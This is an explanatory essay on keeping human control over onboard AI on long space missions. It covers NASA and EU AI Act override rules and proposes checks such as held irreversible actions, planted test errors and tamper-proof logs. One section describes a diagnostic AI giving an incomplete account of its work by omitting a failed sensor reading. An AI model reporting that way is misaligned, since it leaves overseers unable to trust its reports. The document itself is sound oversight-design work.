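The current version of NASA's human-systems standard, NASA-STD-3001 (14 July 2026), requires automated systems to give the human operator "the ability to safely override and shut down" the automation. A decision aid must explain its advice and warn the operator when it cannot handle a problem. If an automated system asks a person to take over and nobody does, the system must stay in a safe state. None of these requirements applies "when time to effect is too short to allow successful human intervention". A separate NASA standard for crewed spacecraft requires that the crew be able to override automation, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

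An override usually stops something, but a crew may also need to start something when the AI has detected no need for it. NASA therefore requires a way to trigger emergency responses by hand, without going through a display, so an astronaut who smells smoke can act even if the software has not detected a fire.

The standard gives "the human operator" the power to override, so each mission still has to decide whether the engineer can stop a machine alone when the commander disagrees. NASA also requires a private voice channel to the ground for family and medical matters. A junior astronaut on the way to Mars could use the same channel to dispute a commander's decision, with recorded messages replacing live calls.

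The European Union's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI to enable overseers to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, so it would not require a second person to check an AI's diagnosis of a scrubber. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police and border control.

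Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists AI made exclusively for military purposes among the exemptions, so a navy's own system would fall outside the Act. An American spacecraft's system probably would too, because the Act covers AI that someone sells, puts into service or uses in the EU.

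Awareness of automation bias is also hard to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily address. Awareness is not enough either, since teaching students about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. A crew needs arrangements that work even when nobody aboard is thinking about the bias.

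### Holding irreversible actions for an answer

One such arrangement lets the crew and the AI take reversible actions immediately but holds irreversible ones until someone on Earth has replied, so that any mistake made before then can be repaired. In the 2015 ammonia alarm, for example, taking shelter was reversible, but venting the ammonia would not have been.

Waiting makes sense when it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *q* the chance that Earth would catch the mistake, *M* the harm the mistake would do, and *D* the harm from waiting. The crew should wait when

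*pqM* > *D*.

If *p* is 5%, *q* is 80% and *M* is 100, waiting is worthwhile if it does less than 4 units of harm. On this basis, permanently disabling a spare pump could wait an hour, but fighting a fire could not.

Nobody appears to have compared crews with and without such a rule, so the case for it rests on this reasoning and on single events. Crews could also dislike it. Mavrakis and colleagues note that astronauts who had worked with a 50-second delay on the space station wanted more autonomy and less back-and-forth with the ground. A short list of held actions, agreed before launch, would intrude less than a general duty to ask.

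The list would never be perfect, because waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the scrubber example, the crew would be impaired before an answer came. Controllers on Earth can also answer too soon, as Houston did when it gave an all-clear during the ammonia alarm and then withdrew it. The rule also has to cover a communications blackout, perhaps by returning the decision to the crew after a set deadline.

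### A second instrument or a second model

A crew can check the ship's AI against a handheld gas meter with its own battery and sensor, even if the ship's wiring or software has failed. The procedure must require the crew to compare the readings whether or not they have doubts, because a backup instrument doesn't help if it is neglected, as the Loran-C receiver was on the *Royal Majesty*.

Each extra instrument adds weight and needs calibration. When two meters disagree, the crew knows that one is wrong but not which. Testing both on a sealed sample of gas at a known concentration could identify the faulty meter, and the sample could add less weight than a third meter.

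A second AI model adds no weight if the computer has room for it, but it is a weaker check. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and err independently, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If 30% of each model's errors have a shared cause, the beta-factor model raises that to about 1.6%. Two models that read the same broken sensor will share at least that cause of error.

Agreement between models can also make people less careful. In the AI panel experiment, participants seldom resisted three systems that were unanimously wrong. A crew would get more from the second model by giving it the raw readings without the first model's diagnosis. If the two models then disagreed, someone should check in person. If they agreed, the crew should still make any check it would have made with one model.

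### Writing judgments down first

Each crew member could write down a likely cause and how sure they are before the commander speaks or anyone opens the AI's diagnosis. With four people, this might take two minutes. The engineer would then record their doubt before knowing it was unwelcome. Because everyone has to write something, the social penalty *s* in the dissent model should be smaller for writing a doubt than for interrupting a discussion to raise one.

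The evidence for writing down answers first is indirect. Directive leaders narrow a group's discussion, and the student teams who wrote first relied on a faulty chatbot less than individuals did, but neither finding isolates the effect of writing first.

Berger and colleagues found that people tend to keep an answer once they have given it, even when the AI correctly contradicts them. This is the main weakness of having people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. It could reduce commission errors, in which people follow wrong AI advice, but increase wrongful overrides. Asking each person to add which reading would change their mind might help, because the crew could then take that reading.

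### A rotating duty to challenge

A crew could also give one member the job of arguing against the AI's diagnosis, and rotate the job weekly. Objecting would then be part of that person's work, so it would be less likely to look like disloyalty.

Assigned dissent is a poor substitute for sincere dissent. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. A likely reason is that listeners discount an argument they think the speaker doesn't believe, and an assigned dissenter gives up sooner.

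Assigning the duty to object by rota could weaken sincere dissent. In a crew of four, the engineer has the duty one week in four and may leave objections to others the rest of the time. During the engineer's own week, the crew may mistake a real alarm for a routine objection.

A narrower duty might avoid some of this. The challenger would have to name one reading that should differ if the AI were wrong, then take it. An unexpected pressure reading is just as informative whether or not the challenger was sincere. Nobody seems to have tested this version on a crew, but it would be easy to try in a simulated habitat.

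### Planned test faults

Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage so that screeners regularly have something to find. Mission control could similarly have an onboard AI occasionally give a wrong answer and tell the crew it was wrong as soon as they accept or reject it. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study detected more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which suggests that it helps to remind people regularly that automation can fail.

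The drift model gives an idea of how many tests a crew would need. In that model, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the crew sets its checking rate at ten times the error rate it perceived the month before. If a further share *t* of outputs contains planted errors that the crew always hears about, the checking rate *c* settles where

*c* = 10(0.05*c* + *t*), or *c* = 20*t*.

Planting one error in every 100 outputs would keep the checking rate at 20%, and planting two would keep it at 40%. Without planted errors, the rate would fall towards zero. These figures depend on the model's rule being accurate, and nobody has measured it in a crew.

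Staged emergencies would be a bad way to do this. With one a week, the crew would face 52 false emergencies a year and, at the space station's rate, 1.7 real ones. A crew member who assumed every emergency was a test would be right 97% of the time. Planted errors belong in routine outputs, and separate software must block any harmful step the crew approves. The crew should agree to the practice before launch, since discovering it later would give them good reason to distrust both the AI and mission control. Even with these precautions, the crew may learn to spot the kinds of error that engineers invent but still miss those the AI makes.

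### Limits tied to sleep

A mission could bar anyone who has slept less than six hours from approving a held action alone. The laboratory experiments suggest limiting watchkeeping first, because tiredness harmed simple watching more than checking a diagnosis. A tired astronaut may therefore do more harm by watching a quiet display alone than by reviewing a repair with others.

The limit should depend on a short alertness test or a wrist monitor rather than on self-reports, because the man with insomnia in Mars-500 rated himself no more tired than a crewmate without insomnia. The drawback is that someone who kept failing the test would lose part of their job for months. If the rule relied on sleep diaries, they might start hiding bad nights to avoid this.

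A crew of four could usually follow a rule that required two rested people. If each person independently has a 19% chance of a short night, as in the Australian winter crews, at least two will be rested on about 98% of mornings. If a night of alarms raises each person's chance of being short of sleep to 50%, that figure drops to 69%. With fewer than two people rested, the crew would have to suspend the rule when it was most likely to need it, so the plan should state who may do that.

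### Records for later review

Reviewers on Earth can't hear an appeal in time to change an urgent decision, but they can examine the decision afterwards, with more time and rest than the crew had. NASA already requires automated systems to record their performance and make the data available to both the crew and the ground. The triage prototype records every request, check, explanation and approval in a log that nobody can edit.

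The main benefit would be an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which reviewers could get by checking a random sample of outputs. If they found no errors in 50 outputs, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%. That is too imprecise to justify stopping checks, but it would correct a crew's belief that the AI was never wrong.

Reviewing takes staff time and bandwidth on a slow link. It may also make people cautious about what they say near a microphone, and a detached crew could see the results as interference. In SIRIUS-21, support ratings apparently rose because control had fixed a server, so reviewers who send back useful help will probably get more cooperation than those who grade the crew.

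### What an AI may leave out of its own account

Asking the AI what it did would be easier than searching a log, but its answer may be incomplete. A diagnostic AI might try to compare two carbon dioxide sensors, fail to read the second, and report a stuck valve without mentioning the failed reading.

Every sentence in such a report could be true. The crew would have little reason to ask about the second sensor, because the report would look complete. NASA requires a decision aid to warn people when a situation is beyond its capabilities, but that requirement doesn't help if the aid doesn't give the warning.

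The software that fetches readings for the AI can record which sensors were read. In the design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, the language model does not keep the official record, and its conversation with the crew does not count as evidence about the state of the ship. A display could take "second sensor: not read" directly from that record. But the record would not show whether the AI used the readings it retrieved. An AI can retrieve a reading and ignore it, just as some people opened contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway.

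### The case for giving the AI more authority

Someone who trusts the AI could object that these measures slow it down for people who are in no condition to judge. Carbon dioxide impairs thinking, so in the scrubber example the crew becomes less fit to oversee the AI with every minute of discussion. NASA recommends automation where people cannot respond quickly enough or would be exposed to danger. Tokadlı and Dorneich's *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* describes AI teammates that would adapt their behaviour to what they judge the people need. On long-distance space missions, such a system might join a full crew or take an astronaut's place.

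A simple calculation can support this view. Suppose that an AI is right 95% of the time, and that an impaired crew rejects 40% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its correct ones. For every 100 recommendations, the crew prevents two errors and makes 9.5 needless overrides on average. Its veto therefore does more harm than good unless a wrong action is at least 4.75 times as harmful as a needless override.

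That ratio is plausible for a life-support system, where a wrong action may kill. The 95% figure also probably applies only to familiar faults, and the AI could do much worse on unfamiliar ones. But a crew that has passed out can't use its veto, so any sensible plan has to give the AI some authority.

It is harder to say who should decide that the crew is impaired. If the AI infers it from the carbon dioxide reading, a faulty sensor could both produce the wrong diagnosis and remove the engineer's power to dispute it, which would build a common-cause failure into the rules. Handing over control when nobody answers a direct question, or when the crew asks, would not depend on the disputed sensor. Tiredness alone is a poor reason to transfer control, given how carefully the Berlin students checked after a night awake.

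A crew that seldom makes decisions will be worse at making them when the AI fails. NASA warns that higher levels of automation can erode skills and awareness, even as they reduce errors and workload.

Wood adds that reliability is only one part of trust. A targeting system can hit vehicles reliably and take no account of civilians nearby, so people can't judge from its hit rate whether it should have fired. An AI could also diagnose faults accurately and still sacrifice the wrong thing to fix them. Wood proposes that people treat opaque systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs, and remain responsible for the results. The analogy is useful for thinking about responsibility, but it is a riskier guide to how much freedom an AI should have if a crew bases its confidence on months of easy successes.

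The case for AI authority is strongest for fast protective steps that people can undo, such as closing vents, which spacecraft software already does automatically. Lopez-Francos and colleagues set a similar limit in a second scenario, where a lunar base's power supply becomes unstable. A robot photographs the suspect connector and finds it half-inserted, dusty and hot. If people are at the base, they choose whether to isolate the connector, reroute the power or make a repair. If the base is empty, the software may take only reversible steps that people have authorised in advance.

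### The ammonia alarm in the proposed triage system

The same researchers' main scenario, published in October 2026, moves the 2015 ammonia alarm to a ship bound for Mars and shows how several of the measures would work together.

When the alarm sounds, pre-approved software closes the ventilation. The AI tells the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is there. It then asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets, an unusual noise or equipment behaving oddly, and records their exact words alongside its own interpretation.

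A separate diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading, and some other fault in the cooling system. Nobody noticed any signs of ammonia, which makes a leak less likely, but the module stays closed because a leak could kill. The program needs a measurement from inside the module, so a small flying robot already there goes to the heat exchanger where the leak would be, takes pictures, and measures temperatures and ammonia. The robot has a time limit and fixed conditions for stopping.

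The robot finds no ammonia, and other data show that a relay computer is in an inconsistent state, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation. The AI tells the crew which observations changed the ranking of explanations. Once the crew approves, a fixed procedure restarts the computer and the alarm clears. The system still doesn't declare the module safe until it has an independent measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation.

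A calculation with invented figures shows why the last measurement matters. Suppose a leak and a false alarm are equally likely at first. The crew would notice nothing in 40% of real leaks and 98% of false alarms, and the robot would find nothing in 10% of real leaks and 99% of false alarms. If the two observations are independent, the chance of a leak falls from 50% to 29% after the crew report noticing nothing, and to 4% after the robot finds nothing. A 4% chance of ammonia is still too high for anyone to take off a respirator.

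The design mainly supports the first two steps of an override, noticing a problem and judging the AI wrong. The robot is an independent instrument, and the AI has to ask what people saw before it acts on an explanation. The design does less to help people speak up and agree. The scenario lets "the crew" accept, modify, decline or defer a proposal, but it doesn't cover a case where the commander accepts and the engineer wants to defer. The AI could ask each person separately for observations and a private estimate before showing its ranking, which would add written judgments and take almost no extra time.

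In the demonstration, a wheeled robot stood in for the flying one and drove to a mock equipment rack. All the evidence pointed towards a false alarm. Lopez-Francos and colleagues plan to test cases where evidence is missing, delayed or conflicting. In a revealing trial, one crew member would report a stinging smell while the robot's faulty sensor showed clean air. The researchers could then see whether the other three kept the hatch closed.
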